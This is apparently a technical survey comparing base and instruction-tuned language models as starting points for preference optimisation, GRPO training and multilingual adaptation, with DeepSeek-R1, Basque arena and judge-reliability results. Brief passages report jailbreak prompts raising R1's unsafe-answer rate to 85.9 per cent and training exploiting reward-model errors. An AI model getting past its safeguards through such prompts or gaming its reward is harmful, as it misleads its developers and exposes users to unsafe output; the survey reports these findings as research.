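For English chat, the evidence supports starting from a good instruct model and using preference optimisation. Further SFT of such a model on general-purpose data is riskier, because it tends to pull the model towards the quality of the new answers. The order of training matters more for a raw base model. Some SFT on good answers should come before preference optimisation, or the loss should include an SFT term. KTO may be an exception, but the evidence for this comes from one model.

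The experiments provide much less evidence about why starting from the instruct model works better, because they never match the two kinds of model for the amount and quality of earlier post-training. A better test would apply DPO to successive checkpoints of a documented series such as Olmo 3, once on each checkpoint's own answers and once on a shared set of preference pairs. If the gains on the shared pairs were equal, as they nearly were for EuroLLM once the base model had a URIAL prompt, then the instruct model's advantage in English would come entirely from its better performance before DPO.

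## Reinforcement learning from a base or an instruction-tuned start

DPO usually trains on answers collected beforehand. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers throughout training, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely and the others less likely. The starting model therefore supplies all of the early training data.

The score can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the final answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends a program wherever the task allows one. A program gives the same answer the same score every time and uses almost no compute, whereas a reward model only approximates what people want, and training can exploit its errors. Programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness.

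### Scoring a group of answers

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, GRPO samples a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G and gives each answer an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. It also limits how much a single step can change an answer's probability, and some versions add the KL penalty from the InstructGPT objective. PPO, an older algorithm, uses a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

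Suppose a model answers a question four times and is right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

| Correct answers out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
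| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing. (The formula gives 0/0 there, and software normally adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

If a model solves a question with probability p, a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. With 16 answers per question, this probability is 56 per cent for a question the model solves once in 20 attempts, but only 1.6 per cent for one it solves once in 1,000. The formula is symmetrical in p and 1 − p, so a strong instruct model learns equally little from questions it almost always gets right.

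A base model can also fail because it never states a final answer that the program can read. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied GRPO directly to the Qwen3-4B base model, and the share of responses without a valid final answer fell from 40.8 to 2.7 per cent during training. Some of the improvement in such a run therefore comes from learning the format, which an instruct model already follows. An extra reward for the right format helps because wrong answers then differ in score, so the model learns something even from a group with no correct answer.

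GRPO can also make answers longer without making them better. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that GRPO normally divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is then penalised a tenth as much per token as one of 100 tokens, so training favours longer wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. It produced much shorter wrong answers with similar accuracy, so longer answers alone are weak evidence that a model has learned to reason.

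### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, without any SFT. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, and programs scored only correctness and format. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The figure of 71.0 in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) probably comes from an earlier version of DeepSeek's report.

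R1-Zero was a poor general assistant, and its reasoning was hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the same base model with SFT on a few thousand worked solutions (Dev1 in the table), then with reinforcement learning (Dev2). It used the resulting model to generate most of a new set of 800,000 examples, trained the base model on that set (Dev3), and finished with more reinforcement learning.

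| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1: small SFT | Dev2: then RL | Dev3: large SFT | R1: then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics competition) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
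| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The fairest comparison is between R1-Zero, which had reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks without SFT, and Dev2, which had it after SFT. R1-Zero did better in mathematics and science, while Dev2 did better in programming and following instructions. DeepSeek suggests that SFT can hold a model back because human solutions often leave out the checking and backtracking that help a model reason.

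The mathematics results fit that explanation, but the two runs differed in other ways. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 41,000 for both reinforcement-learning stages of R1. DeepSeek also doubled R1-Zero's length limit to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and accuracy jumped at that point. Dev2 trained with a limit of 32,768 tokens and had an extra reward for keeping to one language. Any of these differences could account for a few points on AIME.

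R1 also depended on RL from the base model. DeepSeek made R1's first SFT examples by sampling solutions from R1-Zero, keeping the correct and readable ones, and having people and another model rewrite them. Training the base model on those few thousand examples alone raised its AIME score from about 16 to 59 per cent, a gain roughly 70 per cent as large as R1-Zero's. A small SFT set can evidently improve a model a great deal once another model has found the solutions.

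### Mixed languages

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution. Its reward depended on the final answer and the layout, so mixing languages did not lower it. DeepSeek attributes the switching to the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

R_language = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

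This score is added directly to the total reward. Leaving the format reward aside, a correct answer entirely in the wrong language and a wrong answer entirely in the right language both score 1. But GRPO can magnify a small difference in language. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, but two are fully in the target language and two are only 80 per cent in it. The totals are 2.0, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.8. Subtracting the mean of 1.9 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.1 gives advantages of +1 and −1, as large as those for right and wrong answers in the earlier example.

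DeepSeek tested a language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already had SFT on R1's data. Without the reward, language consistency declined steadily during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower. An SFT stage therefore does not prevent language mixing if later training does not reward consistency.

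The experiment provides little evidence about other languages, because all of DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning questions were in Chinese or English. DeepSeek warns that R1 may reason and even reply in English when someone asks a question in a language other than Chinese or English.

### Comparing the starting points

Few studies apply the same reinforcement learning to both a base model and its released instruct version. In the closest experiment, by Misra and colleagues, a small OLMo 2 base model did far better at school mathematics when SFT came before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found the reverse in competition mathematics. The OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters, probably needs more help to produce its first correct solutions than DeepSeek's, with 671 billion.

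DeepSeek's early attempts also suggest that the strength of the base model matters. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve on AIME after reinforcement learning, and their longer answers became repetitive. Models with 32 billion or more parameters did improve.

Besides size, the base model's pretraining also seems to matter. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 per cent for Qwen's own instruct version. This compares two ways of training the same base model, not reinforcement learning from two starts. Liu and colleagues found that the plain Llama-3.2-3B base model hardly gained from reinforcement learning, but gained much more after further pretraining on mathematical text.

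The size of the gain from reinforcement learning on a base model is hard to measure because it depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three prompt templates and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics tests.

| Template | Before training | After, with suitable questions | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero template | 7.9 | about 40 | about 32 |
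| Qwen's own template | 24.2 | about 40 | about 16 |
| None | 33.1 | about 40 | about 7 |

The model reached about the same final performance each time. With the R1-Zero template, most of the gain was a recovery of performance that the template had reduced. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined to their answers, which would make the base models similar to models that have been through SFT. A fair comparison with an instruct model would have to test the base model with its best prompt before training.

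Overlap between training data and test questions is another problem. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which rewards unrelated to correctness raised scores as much as rewards for correct answers did, apparently because the base model had already seen the test questions. For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, they removed questions that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining data. They trained the base model on mathematics, code, precise instructions, general chat and a mixture of these. Running the same training from Olmo 3's public SFT checkpoint would isolate the effect of the starting model much better than comparing R1-Zero with R1.

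Published results from base models also look better than they would for the average base model, because researchers mostly experiment on ones that already work fairly well. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) started from the base version of Qwen3-4B but used the instruct version of Llama-3.2-3B because the Llama base model did not follow instructions reliably. Open projects on code and images generally start from instruct models because training from a base model is unstable and less effective in those areas.

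The Llama instruct model gained less on checkable tasks than the Qwen base model did with the same prompts, rewards and settings. The models differ in both family and earlier training, so this result does not show that instruct models learn less.

### Helpfulness and safety

A model can improve at mathematics without becoming a better assistant. R1-Zero won 24.7 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while DeepSeek-V3, an instruct model built on the same base, won 70.0 per cent. On IFEval, R1-Zero scored 46.6, lower than the 58.6 scored by the base model it started from.

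The Llama experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* separate the two kinds of skill more cleanly, because only the questions and the reward changed.

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Mathematics questions, answers checked | 46.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Web questions, answers checked | 42.6 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Mathematics questions, reward model | 47.8 | 29.9 | 31.4 |

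Training with a verifier barely changed scores on the two conversational tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Training on chat requests with a reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9, respectively, while results on most checkable tasks stayed close to those of the other runs. The instruct model evidently did not need a verifier to maintain its mathematical ability.

R1's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 62.1 to 87.6 in the last stage, when DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety. Some of the improvement may be specific to such tests, because DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on judgements that DeepSeek-V3 made using Arena-Hard's prompt format, which brought the training reward close to what these tests measure. DeepSeek also found that the helpfulness reward could keep rising while programming ability fell, and it used preference-based rewards for only the final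 400 of 1,700 steps.

Safety did not improve along with helpfulness. On DeepSeek's own test questions, without external filters, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2 per cent of the time and V3 17.6 per cent. With added jailbreak instructions, which are meant to bypass a model's safeguards, the rates were 85.9 per cent for R1 and 36.4 per cent for V3. The two models had the same base but very different post-training, so the gap cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, gave unsafe answers to 12.1 per cent of the jailbreak questions, though OpenAI's own filters may have helped.

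### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

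Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 across the two problems rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent. The trained model is better for someone who wants one answer, but with 256 attempts per problem it solves only the first problem, while the base model almost always solves both.

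Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report this pattern across several model families in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In mathematics, they mostly compared base models with versions that the *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) project trained with GRPO. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. They report the same pattern in code, where training started from an instruct model, so the narrowing isn't limited to base models.

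With hundreds of attempts, a model may also reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning for the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Of six clear cases, five included at least one valid solution, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. They also found that, unlike reinforcement learning, SFT on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems the model could solve.

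Liu and colleagues' findings support the same conclusion. They found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote passages re-examining its work before reinforcement learning, though less often than R1-Zero, and that more of these passages did not reliably mean higher accuracy. DeepSeek had presented this behavior in R1-Zero as an "aha moment" that emerged during training. It accepts part of Liu and colleagues' account, since it says the base model had seen a lot of worked reasoning in pretraining and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

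*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the result for standard training but disputes that the limit is fundamental. When no sample for a problem is correct, training has no solution to reinforce, yet these are the problems the model would have to learn to solve to exceed the limit. A curriculum is meant to overcome this by training the model on easier problems first. The paper tests whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not, given the same number of attempts, which is a stricter test than a rise in pass@1.

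*What RL Brings to Reasoning* looks at individual tokens instead. In one experiment, the base model writes the solution, but the trained model chooses the next token wherever the two disagree. The paper's subtitle describes the contribution of training as "a few decisions the base model would not make". A few such decisions could matter a great deal, because one early mistake can spoil the rest of a solution, and a base model might need hundreds of attempts to get all of those decisions right by chance.

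Pass@1 can therefore be a misleading way to choose between a base model and its instruct version for this kind of training. The instruct version often scores higher on a single attempt, but earlier training may have narrowed the range of solutions it produces. Sampling both models 16 or more times on the training questions would show how many questions each could learn from, and it takes far less compute than two full training runs.

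## How results are measured across languages

A base model can score below its instruct version because it has less knowledge or because it does not reply properly, and tests differ in how much improper replies lower the score. Results outside English are also harder to interpret because many tests are translations and an LLM judge may handle the language poorly.

### Choosing an option and writing an answer

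Software can score a model on a multiple-choice test without having it write anything. The software gives the model the question, computes the probability of each option as a continuation, and counts the most probable one as the answer. A base model can take this test because it only has to continue text and never has to stop. In a free-answer test, the model writes a reply, and people or an LLM judge score it. A base model will do badly on this test if it mentions the right answer and then rambles for a page.

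Two Basque studies show how much results can differ between measures. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on Basque text to produce a new Latxa base model. It averaged 61.4 per cent on 14 Basque tests, 13 of them scored by option probability. Six instruction-tuned versions of it averaged between 59.4 and 61.0 per cent, so instruction tuning did not raise the average on these tests. But when Ponce and Etchegoyhen rated written answers to bare requests on a five-point scale, the Latxa base model had scored 1.6 points below its instruct counterpart.

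Scoring by option probability does not remove the advantage of instruction tuning altogether. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 base and instruct models with up to 104 billion parameters on about 89,000 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the model wrote its choice. In another, it never saw the question. A separate model had turned each option into a statement, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the software picked the statement with the lowest perplexity:

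perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over the statement's tokens. Accuracy on statements rose slowly with model size and was nearly the same for base and instruct models. Accuracy on written choices rose steeply with size, and instruct models reached a given accuracy at smaller sizes than base models did. Ordinary option scoring, checked on 51 of the models, followed the same pattern as written choices. Option scoring still requires a model to read the question and connect it to one of the options, and instruction tuning seems to help with that.

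Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mostly teaches a model to act on preferences it already has. The statement test may also be too coarse to detect a change, since the two most probable statements usually had almost the same perplexity. Base and instruct models also received different prompts for the written choices, which could explain some of the gap between their results on that test.

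Perplexity on ordinary text is even less suitable for comparing base and instruction-tuned models. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared six base models with their chat versions on economics. It reports that perplexity ranked the base models much as a separate benchmark did, but was unreliable for the chat versions.

### When the prompt decides the winner

Changing the examples in the prompt can reverse a comparison without any training, as the 12-example URIAL prompt did for EuroLLM 9B in English.

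*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports larger swings on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. It counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Worked examples raised the Qwen3-8B base model from 52.1 to 72.4 per cent but lowered the Llama-3B base model from 62.1 to 46.4, turning Llama's 10-point lead into a 26-point deficit. With a single example, every base model except the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, beat its instruct version.

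The paper concludes that examples help base models, but its figures are mixed. Across five base models and two tests, scores fell with examples in five of the ten comparisons. Testing a base model with only one prompt could therefore understate its ability, whether or not that prompt includes examples.

The order of the models can also stay the same when the prompt format changes. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measures how well a model's ranking of paired answers agrees with a reference ranking. Qwen2.5 instruct models beat their base versions at every size, both with plain prompts and with Qwen's chat template. But the template made the margins of the 3B and 7B instruct models much larger, so the size of the advantage depended on the format.

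### Translated and native tests

The cheapest way to get a test in a new language is to translate an English one. The questions then match across languages, which makes scores easier to compare. But they still reflect what English speakers thought worth asking, and the wording may be unnatural. A test written in the language from the start avoids both problems but has no exact English equivalent.

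BertaQA, a test written in Basque and also available in English, has one set of questions on world topics and another on Basque culture. In Sainz and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 67.1 per cent on world topics and 45.0 on Basque culture when the questions were in Basque, and 77.5 and 50.5 when they were in English. Switching to English raised its scores by 5 to 10 points, while the difference between topics was 22 to 27 points. The model's difficulty with Basque culture was therefore mostly a lack of knowledge, which a translated American exam would not reveal.

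The same issue affects training data. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, asked whether translated instructions are as good as native ones, and whether the usual tests could detect a difference. They used eight base models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen 1.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on instructions that native speakers had written in Spanish, Russian or Chinese, and separately on equal amounts of English instructions translated into that language by Google Translate or by Cohere's language model Command R. Each run used LoRA and a single language.

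The table averages their published scores over the eight models, and for translated data over the two translators.

| Test | Origin | Native training data | Translated training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (questions about articles, Russian) | Native | 28.3 | 26.1 |
| C-Eval (exam questions, Chinese) | Native | 52.7 | 51.1 |
| CMMLU (exam questions, Chinese) | Native | 53.6 | 50.9 |
| XQuAD (copying an answer from a passage) | Translated | 25.1 | 17.5 |
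| MGSM (school mathematics) | Translated | 23.1 | 22.7 |
| M-MMLU (exam questions) | Translated | 42.2 | 41.6 |

Native data did better on the three native tests and on XQuAD, but hardly differed on MGSM and M-MMLU. Someone who ran only those last two would conclude that translated data are just as good. On M-MMLU, the model only has to choose among options, and the questions come from an English exam, so local knowledge brings no advantage. On MGSM the model writes out its reasoning, but only the final number counts. XQuAD is also a translation, but there the model has to produce the exact words of the answer. (The gap is not simply about brevity. When Chen and colleagues accepted any reply containing the right answer, native data still led by about 10 points.)

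Native and translated instructions differ in content as well as style, so Chen and colleagues separated the two. They translated the native instructions into English and back, which kept the local content but added translation errors. Models trained on the back-translated instructions beat models trained on translated English ones in all ten comparisons on CMMLU, but in only six of ten on TyDi QA. Missing local knowledge seems to matter more than translation errors, at least in Chinese. The Russian result is less certain because the training set had only 423 examples.

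Chen and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate could close the gap on structured tests but not on tests of written answers. A developer who tested the lower rate only with multiple-choice questions would miss the gap that remained in written answers.

They argue that some tests don't show the difference because it appears only once a model is good enough. Across models, the advantage of native data correlated with the score after native training, at 0.70 for XQuAD but only 0.25 for TyDi QA. Some of that correlation is automatic because the advantage is calculated from the same score, so a run that happens to score high also appears to have a larger advantage.

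### Replying in the right language

A good answer in the wrong language is useless to many users, but multiple-choice scores don't measure which language a model responds in. DeepSeek measured language consistency as the share of words in the target language. Ponce and Etchegoyhen had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5 on whether it was in the expected language.

| Condition | Spanish and French | Basque |
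|---|---|---|
| Base model, bare request | 4.39 | 4.59 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.87 | 4.89 |
| Instruct model | 4.94 | 4.93 |

These high averages can hide many failures. If every answer in the wrong language received 1 and every other answer 5, an average of 4.39 would mean that 15 per cent of the answers were in the wrong language, and 4.94 would mean 1.5 per cent. The Basque base model probably did better than the others because its developers had trained it specifically on Basque. With URIAL, it replied in Basque, but its answers were less thorough than the instruct model's, scoring 3.55 for depth against 4.44.

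Ponce and Etchegoyhen leave language consistency out of their overall average, so the average can improve while consistency falls. This happened when they raised the number of examples for Llama in Spanish from three to six or twelve. The share of replies in the expected language would be easier to interpret than either kind of average. DeepSeek's word count would also penalise a French answer for quoting an English title or including computer code.

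The judge can also give a passable score to an unusable answer, so Ponce and Etchegoyhen counted two kinds of failure separately. They treated an answer that filled the 2,048-token limit as endless, and counted computer code as an error when the request was outside the coding category. Both checks work in any language and need no judge.

### Judges outside English

Researchers usually justify using LLM judges by citing a 2023 result in which GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80 per cent of comparisons, all in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys how researchers have used LLM judges beyond English. Of 650 papers on LLM judges in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language research, only 33 used one to evaluate output in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of the 33 relied on a single judge, and only one paper combined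 the verdicts of several. The survey also warns that judges often overrate performance in low-resource languages.

The choice of judge can determine a study's conclusion. Chen and colleagues gave their models 50 translated open-ended questions in each language and had two judges score every answer from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 250. GPT-4 Turbo gave models trained on native data an average of 166 and those trained on translated data 121. Command R+ gave both groups 155 for the same answers. On another 50 questions that native speakers had written, neither judge's scores differed clearly between the two groups.

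Even a single judge may reach different verdicts in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges' English verdicts with their verdicts in other languages, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If a judge accepts 90 per cent of answers in each language, its verdicts would agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of them, so an observed rate of 82 per cent gives a kappa of zero. On MGSM, the kappa between Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts in English and Telugu was 0.002. Aya-Expanse-32B, a model built for many languages, also had trouble. Because kappa measures consistency, a high value would not prove that a judge was right in either language.

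M-RewardBench, which Gureja and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests accuracy directly. It covers 23 languages and records how often a model picks the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, report these averages:

| Model | Use | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Judge | 90.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 88.2 |
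| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 81.1 |
| Magistral-Small-2509 | Judge | 78.9 |

The Skywork reward model was trained only on English preferences, but its underlying model is multilingual. Its score is good evidence that a preference for better answers can transfer between languages. An average over 23 languages may still hide poor results in some of them.

Zhang and colleagues used two of these judges on m-ArenaHard 2.1, a multilingual version of Arena-Hard with 498 requests per language in coding, creative writing and mathematics. They compared two models trained with DPO against their starting versions, which they call "base" although both are instruct models. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, with a correction for length.

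| Language | EuroLLM 9B, Qwen judge | EuroLLM 9B, Magistral judge | Tiny Aya 3B, Qwen judge | Tiny Aya 3B, Magistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |

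By the Qwen judge's verdicts, Tiny Aya improved in all seven languages, by an average of 11 points over an even split. By Magistral's, it improved by less than 2 points on average and got worse in Danish and English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Magistral is a weak judge of other languages, and its M-RewardBench score supports them. But random errors would not produce so large a disagreement. If the true win rate is w and a judge is right with probability a, the measured rate is

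w·a + (1 − w)(1 − a)

A true rate of 63.5 per cent would give Qwen's average of 61.0 at its benchmark accuracy. At Magistral's accuracy it would give about 58, not the 52 that Magistral recorded. (Both judges are probably less accurate on pairs from two such similar models, but that alone would not make them disagree in English.)

Another possible reason is that the Skywork model, which selected the training pairs, is built on Qwen3. Training may have moved the answers towards features that Qwen models in particular reward. Zhang and colleagues did not check this, and a judge from a third model family would help test this explanation.

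### The Basque arena

Human judgements are expensive to collect in any language, and researchers often have almost none for small languages. Sainz and colleagues invited Basque speakers to compare chatbots online over 14 days. About 1,680 people took part and recorded 12,890 preferences. Most had a university degree and spoke Basque natively or at a high level.

Sainz and colleagues let participants write any request in Basque and showed them answers from two of 21 chatbots. Participants voted separately on content and on the quality of the Basque, choosing A, B or a tie each time. If the two votes conflicted, they also chose which answer was better overall. All the models had the same system prompt and sampling settings. The researchers offered prizes to attract participants, but the prizes also attracted people who voted carelessly to win, and the researchers banned those they could identify.

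The votes were converted into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. According to the appendix, a model of strength θ scores 400·θ + 1000, and its chance of beating another model depends on e^θ. A 100-point lead would then mean an expected win rate of 1/(1 + e^(−100/400)), or 56 per cent. But the appendix also describes the scores as consistent with Elo, the chess rating system, which uses powers of 10 instead of e. On that scale, the same lead means 64 per cent.

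| Lead in points | Win rate by the printed formula | Win rate on the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 52 | 54 |
| 100 | 56 | 64 |
| 300 | 68 | 85 |
| 466 (GPT-4o over Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 76 | 94 |

The published confidence intervals suggest that the scores are on the Elo scale. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each chatbot took part in about 1,230. With that many votes, the margin of error at 90 per cent confidence should be roughly 38 points under the printed formula or 16 points on the Elo scale, and somewhat smaller if many votes were ties. Most of the published intervals are between 11 and 17 points, so the printed formula probably contains an error, and the last column is the better guide.

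Separate votes on content and language helped locate a model's weaknesses. Sainz and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Basque model scored 1083 for language, almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1082) and GPT-4o (1093). For content it scored 1127, behind Claude (1150) and GPT-4o (1183). A single overall vote would have shown that the model was behind, but not that the gap was mainly in content.

### How well benchmarks predict the votes

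Sainz and colleagues compared the arena results with benchmark results using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Average scores on the Basque benchmarks had correlations above 0.80 with the arena scores for content, language and overall preference. The correlation was highest for tests written natively in Basque: EusProficiency, EusTrivia, EusExams and BertaQA.

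Average scores on the English benchmarks correlated positively with the arena scores, but not to a statistically significant degree, and average scores on the Spanish benchmarks did not correlate with them. Some individual tests in those languages had strongly negative correlations, because training that improved a model's Basque often damaged its English and Spanish. Averaging a model's scores across many languages could therefore hide the improvement that Basque speakers noticed. Scores on BertaQA's questions about Basque culture were an exception, and predicted the arena votes about as well in English as in Basque.

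Even when benchmark and arena results have a correlation above 0.80, an individual model can rank very differently on the two. Among the eighteen 8B models, the published scores give an overall correlation of 0.875, and one model accounts for most of the disagreement. Sainz and colleagues trained this model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on plain Basque text, without further instruction data. It ranked 4th on the Basque benchmarks but 13th in the arena. The benchmarks mostly measured knowledge, which the model had evidently kept or gained while losing some of its ability to converse.

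For the same reason, the correlation does not justify using benchmarks to compare base and instruct models. Sainz and colleagues left base models out of the arena because they cannot follow instructions. The Latxa base model would have ranked 5th among the 8B models on the benchmarks, but almost certainly near the bottom in the arena. Rankings can also differ among strong chat models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on every Basque benchmark on which both were tested, but participants preferred GPT-4o.

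### What a fair comparison should report

For each language, a comparison of base and instruct models should report at least the following:

- Scores before and after training, with probability-scored tests and written answers kept apart. English scores belong beside them, since a gain in one language may come at the expense of another.
- The exact prompt, including the template and the number and language of any examples. Each model needs a test both with and without examples, because neither format is neutral.
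- Which tests are translations, and at least one result from a native test. If no native test exists, the comparison should say so.
- The share of replies in the expected language, and the share that never end or contain stray code.
- Verdicts from two judges of different model families, neither related to the reward model used in training, and a check against speakers of the language. Even 200 human comparisons leave a margin of about 7 percentage points either way, enough to detect a large gap but not the 2-point differences on which many papers rest.
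- Raw win rates and the number of ties alongside any arena score, so that readers do not have to reconstruct the scale.

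## Adding a language: starting from the base or the instruction-tuned model

Developers usually teach a model a new language through continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on plain text in that language. The model also has to learn to answer requests, and the two kinds of training can come in three orders:

- Language first: train a base model on text in the language, then on instructions.
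- Both at once: train a base model on a mixture of text and instructions.
- Instructions first: take an instruct model whose developer worked mostly in English, then teach it the language.

Most projects train the base model on the new language before instruction-tuning it. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, explains that training an instruct model further can erode its ability to follow instructions and weaken its safety training. Starting from the base model avoids that risk but gives up the developer's post-training, which a team working on a small language rarely has the data to replace.

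### Eighteen versions of an 8B model

Sainz and colleagues compared all three orders in Basque, which has about a thousandth as much text as English in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. They started from three models with 8 billion parameters each: the Llama 3.1 base model (the "English base" below), the Latxa model they made from it by continued pretraining (the "Basque base"), and Llama 3.1 Instruct. The training data were 4.3 million Basque documents (about 3.5 billion tokens), a million English instructions with answers, and Basque translations of such instructions.

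Each kind of data could be included or left out, which gives eight mixtures for each starting model and 24 combinations in all. Sainz and colleagues left out the combinations that would have repeated a model's earlier training, leaving 18 versions, including Llama 3.1 Instruct with no further training. When a version used both text and instructions, they trained it on both in a single run.

The English instructions came from Llama 3.1 Instruct. Sainz and colleagues gave it only the opening of a chat, up to the marker that begins the user's turn, and the model wrote a plausible request and then answered it. Many public instruction sets contain answers from a stronger model, and a version trained on those answers might beat Llama 3.1 Instruct because of them, regardless of its starting point. Sainz and colleagues also had the Basque base model translate the instructions, to keep other models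 out of the translations.

The table gives the average accuracy on 14 Basque benchmarks, followed by the overall score in the arena where Basque speakers compared answers.

| Training data | English base | Basque base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 / – | 61.4 / – | 51.8 / 722 |
| English instructions | – | 60.9 / 1005 | – |
| Basque instructions | 52.9 / 896 | 59.6 / 991 | 56.8 / 918 |
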